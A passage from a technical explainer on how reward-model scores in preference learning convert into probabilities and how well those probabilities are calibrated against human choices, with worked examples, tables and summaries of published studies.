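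A's score alone is 2.1, and its sigmoid is 0.891. Adding an offset c(x) of 5 raises the score to 7.1 and the sigmoid to 0.999, although the models with and without the offset fit the data equally well. The sigmoid looks like a probability but depends on an offset that the preference labels don't determine. A single-response classifier doesn't have this problem, because its labels determine the zero point of its scores.

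*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves that the offset doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, so r and r′ lead to the same one. With the usual penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model π₀, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

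### Scores for different prompts

The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so a poem that scores 2.1 is not necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores 0.7. NVIDIA warns on the model card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* that a higher score means higher quality only among responses to the same prompt.

In practice, the offsets are not random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, where people had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the top 30% of the pool by raw score. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers removed the offsets by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points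 for all six models, and fell most for two Skywork models trained only on preference pairs.

Raw scores are probably somewhat comparable across prompts because the same weights score every prompt. If vague answers lose most comparisons, the model learns to score them low, so a prompt with only vague answers gets low scores throughout. But much of the difference in scores between prompts is unrelated to quality. In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts explain almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Sorting answers to different prompts by raw score can therefore be useful, but no formula converts the score gap between a poem and a tax explanation into a preference probability.

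A developer who needs comparable scores can add labels that determine the offset. Ratings do this because a regression loss rises when a prompt's average score moves away from its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without this part of the loss. The model trained with it selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, though it was slightly less accurate on pairs from the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). Comparing responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues proposed, would also help. Adding an offset c(x) to each prompt's scores changes the gap in such a pair by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the loss stays the same for every pair only if c is the same for all the prompts that the comparisons connect.

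### What fixes the scale

Multiplying the scores by a constant does change the loss. In the earlier example, where eight in ten people prefer response 1, the average comparison loss is 0.500 at the best score gap. Doubling the scores raises it to 0.615, and halving them raises it to 0.544.

The best scale depends on how often the labels disagree and on how much random error the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits models of people's choices, gives the assumed variance of each option's error as π²/6, or about 1.64. If a developer assumed a variance of 1 instead, the gap between A and B would shrink from 1.4 to 1.09, but the formula would also change, so the probability would still be 0.802.

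The labels depend only on the size of the utility gap relative to the error, so the error variance has to be assumed. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss Transport and Mobility Laboratory, therefore sets the scale parameter to 1. It also describes the two extremes: with unlimited error, every option is equally likely to win, and with no error, the best option always wins.

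A gap of 1.4 means that about 80% of the labelers' choices would favor the first response. The same gap may correspond to a smaller difference in quality in a model trained on experts' labels than in one trained on hurried annotators' labels. A developer who adds the two models' raw scores is therefore adding numbers in different units.

The data also contain little direct information about scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. With one label per pair, a reward model can learn the strength of a preference only from how consistent the labels are across similar pairs. The paper's method also uses other evidence, such as response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In simulations, it matched ordinary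 Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

### The probability that one response beats another

For two responses to the same prompt, the developer puts the score gap into the sigmoid:

| Pair | Score gap | Odds | Probability that people prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.802 |
| B and C | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.750 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.924 |

The first two rows determine the last, because the gaps add and the odds multiply. Human preferences may not follow this rule. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Here the cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.4 + 1.1 − 2.5 = 0. If only 82% of people preferred A to C, the last term would be −1.5, the sum would be 1, and no three scores could reproduce all three probabilities. When matching scores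 exist, they are unique apart from a constant added to all of them.

A policy trained by direct preference optimization also provides score gaps between responses. The score of a response is β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) is its probability under the trained policy and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. If training made one response 20 times as probable as before and another half as probable, the two logarithms differ by log 40, or 3.69. With β at 0.1, the score gap is 0.37, which implies a probability of 0.59 that people prefer the first response.

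### The probability of being the best of several

The Plackett–Luce model, which some developers use to train on whole rankings, extends the same reasoning to any number of responses. A person perceives each response's utility with its own Gumbel error and picks the highest. For response 1 to win, every other response must fall below it, so the earlier integral now contains one factor for each opponent. The result is a softmax over the raw scores:

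P(response i is best) = e^rᵢ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + … + e^rₙ)

The exponentials of the scores for A, B and C are 8.17, 2.01 and 0.67, which sum to 10.85. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of being best of 0.753, 0.186 and 0.062.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to RewardBench 2 in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. In this benchmark, each reward model scores four responses to a prompt. They write the model in terms of the exponentials of the scores, which they call weights, and note that the data determine the weights only up to a common factor. This is equivalent to the free offset, because adding 5 to every score multiplies every weight by e⁵, or about 148, and this factor cancels in the softmax.

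| Quantity | Original scores | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 2.1, 0.7, −0.4 | 7.1, 5.7, 4.6 |
| People prefer A to B | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| People prefer B to C | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| People prefer A to C | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| A, B or C is the best of three | 0.753, 0.186, 0.062 | 0.753, 0.186, 0.062 |
| Sigmoid of A's score alone | 0.891 | 0.999 |

Multiplying A's two pairwise probabilities, 0.802 and 0.924, gives 0.741, while the softmax gives 0.753. The product is the probability that A wins two separate comparisons with independent errors. The softmax gives the probability that one person considering all three responses together picks A. If that person overrates A, the same error helps A against both of the other responses, so the two wins tend to occur together.

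The complete ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.753 × 0.750, or 0.565. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 0.802, which is also the probability from comparing A and B directly.

Near-duplicates distort the softmax. If the policy produces a second copy of B, the formula lowers A's probability of being best from 0.753 to 0.635. A person who noticed that the two copies were identical would still pick A about 75% of the time. The formula gets this wrong because it assumes the random error in people's judgments is independent for each copy, as if they judged the same text twice. Developers who apply a softmax to many samples from one policy should merge the near-duplicates first. Pairwise probabilities do not have this problem, because each depends only on the two responses being compared.

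### A probability for one response

A developer often needs a number for a single response, for example to decide whether to keep it. The developer can get a probability from the reward model by specifying what to compare the response with.

The simplest choice is a single reference response to the same prompt. If the reference scores 1.0, people prefer A to it with probability σ(2.1 − 1.0) = 0.750. The offset cancels because both scores contain it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference, and uses the logarithm of this probability as a training reward. For harmlessness, the references were variations of "I can't answer that", since a response that is at least as harmless as a refusal is good enough.

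A refusal is too easy to beat on helpfulness to be a useful reference. For that quality, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues instead used the score that 85% of the starting model's responses to a prompt fall below, which they estimated from 64 sampled responses per prompt. A response with this score gets a probability of 0.5, even though it outscores 85% of the model's responses. The probability therefore means little unless the developer also reports the reference. Penalizing the sum of the scores during training doesn't replace a reference, because it only roughly centers the scores in each training pair on zero.

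To compare a response with what a model typically writes, the developer can sample K references z₁ to z_K and average the probabilities of beating them:

predicted win rate = (1/K) · [σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z₁)) + … + σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z_K))]

A response's win rate is the probability that a person prefers it to a randomly drawn reference response. If five references score −1.0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.2, response A, which scores 2.1, beats them with probabilities of 0.957, 0.858, 0.769, 0.622 and 0.250. Its predicted win rate is the average of these probabilities, 0.691. Comparing A with the references' average score of 1.0 gives 0.750 instead. The results differ because the sigmoid is curved, so calculating a win rate requires averaging the probabilities rather than the scores.

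The predicted average win rate can be right even when the pairwise probabilities are wrong. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) states that the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives each response the correct average win rate against the policy that produced the training responses. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to a response's score is the sum, over its opponents, of the predicted win rate minus the actual one. If the model can set each score freely, this slope is zero at the minimum, so the errors cancel.

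For example, suppose 80% of people prefer D to E, 80% prefer E to F, and 80% prefer F to D. If the three pairs appear equally often in training, the best fit gives all three responses equal scores and predicts 0.5 for every pair, which is wrong by 0.3 each time. Each response still wins half of its comparisons overall, as predicted.

This result holds only for opponents drawn in the same way as the training responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer sampled. In the example, if F were almost never sampled, the gap between the scores of D and E would rise from 0 to nearly 1.39. A win rate against a newly trained policy is therefore less well supported than a win rate against the policy that supplied the training pairs.

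### Rank among sampled responses

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) instead calculates the share of sampled references that score lower than the response, counting a tie as half. With the same five references, A outscores four, B two and C one.

| Response | Raw score | Preferred to a reference scoring 1.0 | Predicted win rate against five references | Rank among five references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
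| A | 2.1 | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.426 | 0.452 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.2 |

The rank estimates the probability that the reward model scores the response above a random response from the sampled policy. It does not account for human disagreement. If people judged without error, each sigmoid would become 0 or 1 and the predicted win rate would equal the rank. With ordinary disagreement, the predicted win rate is usually closer to 0.5 than the rank is.

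The rank is much less sensitive to how the scores were trained. Balashankar and colleagues prove that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the rank unchanged. Doubling the scores therefore has no effect, and neither does a margin that widens the gaps between scores but keeps their order. Ranks also have the same distribution for every prompt, spread evenly between 0 and 1, if the policy's responses all have different scores and no single response is very probable.

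The method requires extra sampling. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses for each training prompt. Their error bound is √(log(2/δ)/(2K)), where K is the number of responses sampled per prompt and δ is the accepted probability that the error exceeds the bound. With K at 100 and δ at 0.05, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.136 of their true values. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take 738 samples per prompt.

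*InfAlign* calls this rank the calibrated reward and calls a reward model miscalibrated if its raw scores differ from the ranks. A model could be miscalibrated in this sense and still predict human choices perfectly, because how evenly its scores are spread does not depend on how often people agree with its predictions.

Win rates and ranks describe a response relative to others for the same prompt. A mediocre response can have a rank of 0.8 because the alternatives are poor. This explains much of the loss in quality when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted reference averages. Of the 454 responses that each model selected, 29 to 102 fewer came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses after the subtraction, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated responses. Relative measures suit a developer who wants the better responses to every prompt, but they can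 be a poor filter for a data set that should contain only good responses.

### Score gaps in Elo points

Chess organizations and some chatbot leaderboards report strength in Elo points. A player who leads by D points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. To convert a score gap g, we set the two win rates equal:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

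This requires 10^(D/400) = e^g. Taking natural logarithms gives (D/400) · ln 10 = g, and therefore

D = (400 / ln 10) · g ≈ 174 · g.

A score gap of one unit equals about 174 Elo points. A leads B by 243 points and B leads C by 191, so A leads C by 434. Elo ratings also have a free offset, which each organization fixes by convention, for example by choosing a starting rating for new players.

The conversion applies to two responses, but leaderboards compare whole models across many prompts. To compare models, a developer should average the win probabilities over prompts and then convert the average to Elo. Suppose one model's responses score 4 points higher than another's on half of the prompts and 2 points lower on the other half. Its predicted win probabilities are 0.982 and 0.119, which average to 55%, or a lead of 35 Elo points. Converting the average score gap of 1 instead would overstate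 the win rate as 73% and the lead as 174 Elo points.

### Which formula to use

The formulas for preference-trained models below assume the plain comparison loss and scores for the same prompt.

| Kind of model | Score in hand | Valid formula | Event whose probability it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | One raw score | None | None |
| Preference-trained | Raw scores of two responses | σ(r₁ − r₂) | A person prefers response 1 to response 2 |
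| Preference-trained | Raw scores of several responses | Softmax over the scores | A person picks this response as the best of the set |
| Preference-trained | Raw scores of a response and one reference | σ(r − r_ref) | A person prefers the response to that reference |
| Preference-trained | Raw scores of a response and K sampled references | Average of σ(r − r_ref) | A person prefers the response to a random one from the sampled policy |
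| Any model that scores responses | Scores of a response and K sampled references | Share of references with lower scores, ties counting half | The model scores the response above a random one from the sampled policy |
| Preference-trained with a margin | Raw scores of two responses | No exact formula, because the margin widens the gap | None |
| Policy trained by direct preference optimization | Log-probability ratios of two responses | σ(β · difference between the ratios) | A person prefers response 1 to response 2 |
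| Single-response classifier | One logit z, or two logits a and b | σ(z) or σ(a − b) | The response belongs to the class, such as non-toxic |
| Classifier of winners and losers | One logit z | σ(z) | The response beats a random opponent from the training pairs |
| Regression on ratings | Predicted rating | None without a further model fitted to preferences | None |
| Classifier with one class per rating | Rating probabilities of two responses | Sum over s of P(A is rated s) · P(B is rated below s) | A gets a higher rating than B |

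## How well the probabilities match human choices

The sigmoid turns any score gap into a number between 0 and 1, but only people's actual choices can show whether the number is right. Suppose a reward model gives the first response a probability of 0.8 in each of 1,000 preference pairs. If the model is calibrated, people choose the first response in about 800 of them. In symbols, calibration requires

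P(a person prefers response 1 | predicted probability = p) = p

for every p that the model outputs.

A reward model can be calibrated without being accurate. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. If the order of the responses is random, people will prefer the first one half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell which response they prefer.

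### Measuring calibration with bins

A single pair has only one outcome, which isn't enough to check a predicted probability. Developers therefore group pairs with similar predictions into bins and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of pairs in which people chose the response the prediction was for. The table does this for 100 pairs, using the probability that the model gave to the response it favored.

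| Probability given to the favored response | Pairs | Times people chose that response | Observed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.75 and 0.95 lie below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps between the observed share and the predicted probability, weighted by each bin's share of the pairs, which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.06.

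The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people chose the response and 0 if they did not. In the example it is 0.2175, compared with 0.25 for a model that always predicts 0.5. Replacing the three predictions with the observed shares would lower the score only to 0.21, so most of it comes from the mixed outcomes within each bin. A model can reduce that part only by separating clear pairs from contested ones.

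ECE has two weaknesses that matter for reward models. First, errors inside a bin can cancel. If the model predicts 0.7 for two equal-sized groups of pairs whose true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the bin's measured error is zero. Second, chance variation raises ECE in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model that made the same 100 predictions would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so the 0.06 in the example is little evidence of miscalibration.

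### Why each pair counts in both orders

Preference data usually list the chosen response first. If a program bins σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the "first" response therefore wins every time, and the observed share of wins is 1 in every bin. On the 100 pairs above, this mistake produces an ECE of 0.387 instead of 0.06. The faulty ECE reaches zero only if every chosen response gets a probability of 1, so a developer who used it to select models would select the most overconfident ones.

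*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids the problem by entering each pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. If the model gave a probability of 0.95 to the response the person chose, the second entry is a probability of 0.05 for the response they rejected. The reliability diagram is then symmetric about its center. If the model is overconfident, the points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. Binning by the favored response, as in the table, gives the same ECE if the bins are symmetric. The swapped copies add no evidence, so a margin of error should still be calculated from the original number of pairs.

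Some published diagrams cover only half of the probability range. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models for simulated control tasks, has such diagrams because it always stores the preferred item second.

### The share of people and the correct answer

A calibration figure also depends on whose choices, or what kind of answer key, supplied the labels. Suppose a mathematics question has a terse correct answer and a fluent wrong one, and 60% of people prefer the wrong one. A model calibrated to people's choices gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. A study that scores the model against an answer key will count that prediction as an error, because a model calibrated to correctness would give the correct answer a probability near 1.

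The Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, not whether a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly describes a single score as a learned preference signal and not a probability of being correct. It is also necessary to specify which people the probabilities describe. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target human population, whose preferences may differ from those of a language model that supplies the labels. A reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated to an AI judge and still predict incorrectly how often people would choose a response.

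### Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

An early calibration study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), used human choices throughout. The team trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's language models. At each turn the workers saw two responses and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if they were trying to provoke bad behavior. To get enough test pairs for calibration, the team held out 35% of the data instead of the usual 5%.

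Bai and colleagues grouped the test pairs by score gap and plotted accuracy in each group against the sigmoid of the gap. For models trained and tested only on helpfulness, accuracy followed the sigmoid closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning people preferred the higher-scored response somewhat more often than the score gap implied. They present these results as curves and do not summarize them as an expected calibration error (ECE).

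This is good evidence that the plain comparison loss can produce usable probabilities, at least for one company's workers and its 2022 models. Bai and colleagues limit the claim to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they tested.

The same models could be confidently wrong on other material. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model preferred the better response 86% of the time, but it strongly preferred the worse one in three cases. In each, the better response contained an admission of ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In the most extreme case, people had written both responses, while the training data contained only responses from models.

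### RewardUQ's comparison of methods and models

*RewardUQ* tests newer models and also asks how much a reward model's own training data leave undecided. It compares four designs:

| Design | How it estimates uncertainty | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | spread of 20 small networks on one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | spread of 8 sets of small added weights, trained throughout the model | 4 billion |
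| Dropout | spread of 20 passes through a policy trained by direct preference optimization, with random parts of the last hidden state removed | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | range of head weights that fit the data about equally well | 32 billion |

Each design returns a score and a margin of uncertainty, which the researchers use to compute bounds on the preference probability. If two responses score 2.1 and 0.7, each with a margin of 0.3, the gap is between 0.8 and 2.0, and the probability is between 0.69 and 0.88. A second calibration error measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside these bounds.

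The researchers trained models on three data sets of 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10, and the error of the bounds was typically below 0.04. No design was consistently best. Starting from a Skywork model raised accuracy and produced more predictions that were both confident and correct, especially for the two designs that keep the language model frozen.

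The effect of model size on calibration is less clear. Predictions from the 0.6-billion-parameter model clustered around 0.5, and the few confident ones were slightly too confident. *RewardUQ* also attributes the small gains from added size to greater overconfidence in larger models, but this explanation concerns a different measurement, a ranking score that penalizes wrong answers with non-overlapping margins. Together, these findings do not show that larger reward models are generally better or worse calibrated. For the ensemble of heads, however, the error of the bounds rose sharply at 32 billion parameters, which *RewardUQ* interprets as a sign of overfitting.

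The low ECE is partly due to how the researchers chose settings. They tried 27 combinations for the ensemble of heads alone, and for every design they discarded settings whose ECE on about 1,000 validation pairs exceeded 0.05. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy alone could get worse probabilities. The researchers chose the settings on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback, and RewardBench draws largely on questions with known answers. An ECE of 0.10 on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence of how closely the probabilities match the share of people who would choose a response.

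### Reward models on four-way questions

Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, using the probability that each of four candidate responses is the best. They treated the benchmark's correct answer as the outcome, sorted the probabilities for all four responses into ten equal-width bins, and left out the category that allows several correct answers. Their appendix gives the softmax formula with raw scores instead of exponentials, presumably a notation error, since a negative score would otherwise give a negative probability.

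Models with low ECE also tended to be accurate. The relationship was strongest, though still imperfect, for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and "focus", which tests whether a reward model notices off-topic responses. It was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, such as constraints that a program can check. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more gradual in safety and focus, so confidence can track quality, whereas one small mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong.

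Part of the overall relationship may be arithmetic. Imagine a model that is almost certain of one candidate every time and is right with frequency a. A quarter of its predictions are near 1 and come true with frequency a. The other three quarters are near 0 and come true with frequency (1 − a)/3. Its ECE is therefore

¼ · (1 − a) + ¾ · (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2.

At 60% accuracy this is 0.20, and at 90% it is 0.05. An overconfident model looks better calibrated as it gets more answers right, even if its confidence never changes.

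Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, good calibration on pairs does not imply good calibration on sets of four, or vice versa. Suppose people are equally likely to give any of the six rankings of A, B and C, but a model gives the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. Its probability for every pair is 0.5, which is correct, but its probability that A is best is 5/12, when the true figure is 1/3. Bradley–Terry scores could not produce this example, because a probability of 0.5 for every pair requires equal scores, which would give each option a 1/3 chance of being best. A developer should still test the probability that the application will use.

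### One label per pair, and majority labels

The most direct cause of overconfidence is the shape of the comparison loss. If ten people label a pair and seven choose response 1, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If only one person labels it, the loss keeps falling as the gap in favor of the chosen response grows, with no finite minimum point.

| Score gap | Loss with one label for response 1 | Average loss with labels split 7 to 3 |
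|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.356 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.802 |

Repeated training on a single label per pair pushes the predicted probability of the chosen response toward 1. When some people choose response 1 and others choose response 2, the labels for response 2 narrow the gap between the two scores.

Even correct probabilities can produce extreme scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that as a response's chance of winning approaches zero, its fitted score falls without limit. A few very bad responses can then dominate the average score. Suppose 95% of the responses that agree with the user score 1, the other 5% score −30, and responses that disagree score 0. The agreeing responses win about 69% of comparisons with the disagreeing ones, yet their average score is −0.55.

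None of this is a defect of the Bradley–Terry formula. The model computes all its scores with the same weights, so labels on similar pairs can substitute for repeated labels on one pair. The models whose probabilities closely matched human choices in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data were typically trained for one pass over the training data.

Preference data sets typically reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to one majority label, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. If 70% of people prefer response 1, a majority of three random annotators will favor it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. A model trained on such labels therefore gives probabilities that are too extreme for an individual, as with Wang and colleagues' filtered group judgments. Training on the vote shares avoids this and also gives the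 correct likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Disagreements over taste

Annotators want different things, which remains a difficulty even when every vote is kept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual votes in two data sets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with more than slight preferences, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

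| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Most of the split votes therefore reflect taste or interpretation more than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident on such pairs, using versions of Llama 3 8B that they trained themselves and two large published models. The score gaps were about as wide on divisive pairs as on pairs with a clear winner. The models also tended to score one response higher when most annotators had called a tie. The next table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher on MultiPref.

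| Reward model | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on every annotator's label | 0.67 | 0.58 |

These averages would exceed 0.5 even if the model's errors on tied pairs were random, because they always use the larger of the two probabilities. Even so, 0.76 is high for pairs that people found equal. Training on every label brought the average much closer to 0.5.

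Training on every label did not help the model find the divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. When they treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement, the AUROC was 0.458 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.438 for the model trained on every label.

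The Bradley–Terry model allows for differences in taste, since its probability can represent the share of annotators who prefer one response. A single score gap cannot distinguish a split population from an indifferent one, because both call for a gap near zero. But a calibrated model should still produce smaller gaps on pairs that split annotators than on pairs they agree on, and these models did not.

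Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, which gives a distribution for the difference between two rewards. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a strong preference. If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, the predicted share of ties is 90%. If the standard deviation is 2, the predicted share of ties falls to 20%, and 23% of people are predicted to strongly prefer each response. An ordinary reward model would return 0.5 in both cases. The new model raised AUROC on MultiPref to 0.615 with about the same accuracy as before (66.4% against 66.3%), but it is still a weak detector.

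When users' tastes differ, an accurate probability that a response will win does not measure how much it benefits them. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on something the model cannot observe, such as the user's expertise. If pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of winning (the Borda count), not by their average benefit. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 point from a technical answer over a plain one and 40% lose 5. The model accurately predicts that the technical answer wins with probability 0.6 and gives it the higher score, although users lose 1.4 points on average.

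### Several reward models for one population

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement among annotators with a group of reward models instead of one, each with its own ranking of the responses. They call the group *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of models that rank response 1 higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it, regardless of the size of each model's score gap. With ten equally weighted models, if 70% of annotators prefer response 1, seven models should rank it higher.

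The method doesn't need to know who cast which vote. It trains the first reward model on the vote shares, then trains each new one on the remaining error and recalculates the weights after each addition. The researchers trained eight models this way on each of four data sets, starting from Llama 3 8B.

| Data set | Pairs | Labels per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|
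| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 people | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 scores from models | 76% |

On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is easy to beat. On a pair where the vote splits 70/30, it predicts 1, for a squared error of 0.09, while an ordinary reward model can output σ(0.85) = 0.7 and have no error. The experiment shows that a small group can capture a division of opinion, but not that it is better calibrated than the sigmoid of one well-trained model.

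Random variation in the votes also sets a minimum on the average measured error. When four people vote on a pair with a true split of 70/30, even a predictor that outputs exactly 70% has an average squared error of 0.0525 against the observed share.

The stronger reason to use a group of reward models is that each member gives a consistent ranking and can be used to train its own policy, so users could see answers that suit different tastes. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε members are enough for an average squared error of ε, and that a developer can remove members with extreme views with only a limited loss of calibration. However, finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally hard, even when the true vote shares are known. Pairwise votes also can't be used to determine which combinations of opinions real people hold, so the members don't represent actual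 groups of annotators. For the same reason, the share of members that rank a response first among several may not match the share of people who would.

### Cycles, hidden differences and ties

A group can represent preferences that no single set of scores can. If three equally weighted members rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to this cycle give a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

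*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reports such cyclic patterns in human votes from Chatbot Arena, beyond what sampling noise would produce. It attributes them to people noticing some differences more easily than others. Suppose A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, which people would see with unlimited attention. The difference between B and C is obvious, but A's advantages take effort to see. The table uses one of the paper's examples, with all three pairs equally common in training.

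| Pair | Share of people who prefer the first response | Fitted Bradley–Terry probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B and C | 0.88 | 0.75 |

People prefer the better response in every pair, but the fitted model ranks B above A. Each probability is wrong by 0.13. A calibration test would miss most of this error because the predictions 0.73 and 0.75 fall in the same bin, where their errors cancel. With ten bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is only about 0.04.

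There are three reasons not to give cycles too much weight. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* acknowledges that if people pay equal attention to every pair, the scores are only stretched or compressed and the Bradley–Terry model still fits. Chatbot Arena's voters judge chatbots on different prompts, so a cycle among chatbots could arise even if no one has cyclic preferences among three answers to one question. The fitted scores also still reproduce each response's average win rate, which in this example is 0.60 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.26 for C.

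Limited attention causes another problem that calibration checks cannot detect. People may choose about equally between two responses because the responses are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few readers notice. A calibrated model returns about 0.5 in both cases. Collecting more labels to tell which response is better is expensive, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number. Giving annotators more time or better tools would help more, but it would also change the population whose choices the model predicts.

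Ties also shift the probabilities. Suppose 40% of people prefer response 1, 20% prefer response 2 and 40% see no difference. A developer who drops the ties trains the model toward a 67% probability for response 1, which is its share among people with a preference. If an application forces everyone to choose and the undecided pick at random, response 1 wins 60% of the time. Both figures are valid, but a test that counts each tie as half a win for each response will make a model trained without ties look overconfident.

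### Responses unlike the training data

All these sources of error can affect the probabilities on the original data. Training a policy adds another source of error, because the policy learns to write responses that score higher than almost any the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on comparisons from successively better sources.

| Source of the responses | Accuracy |
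|---|---|
| Initial models | 74% |
| Best of several samples, chosen by a reward model | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 67% |

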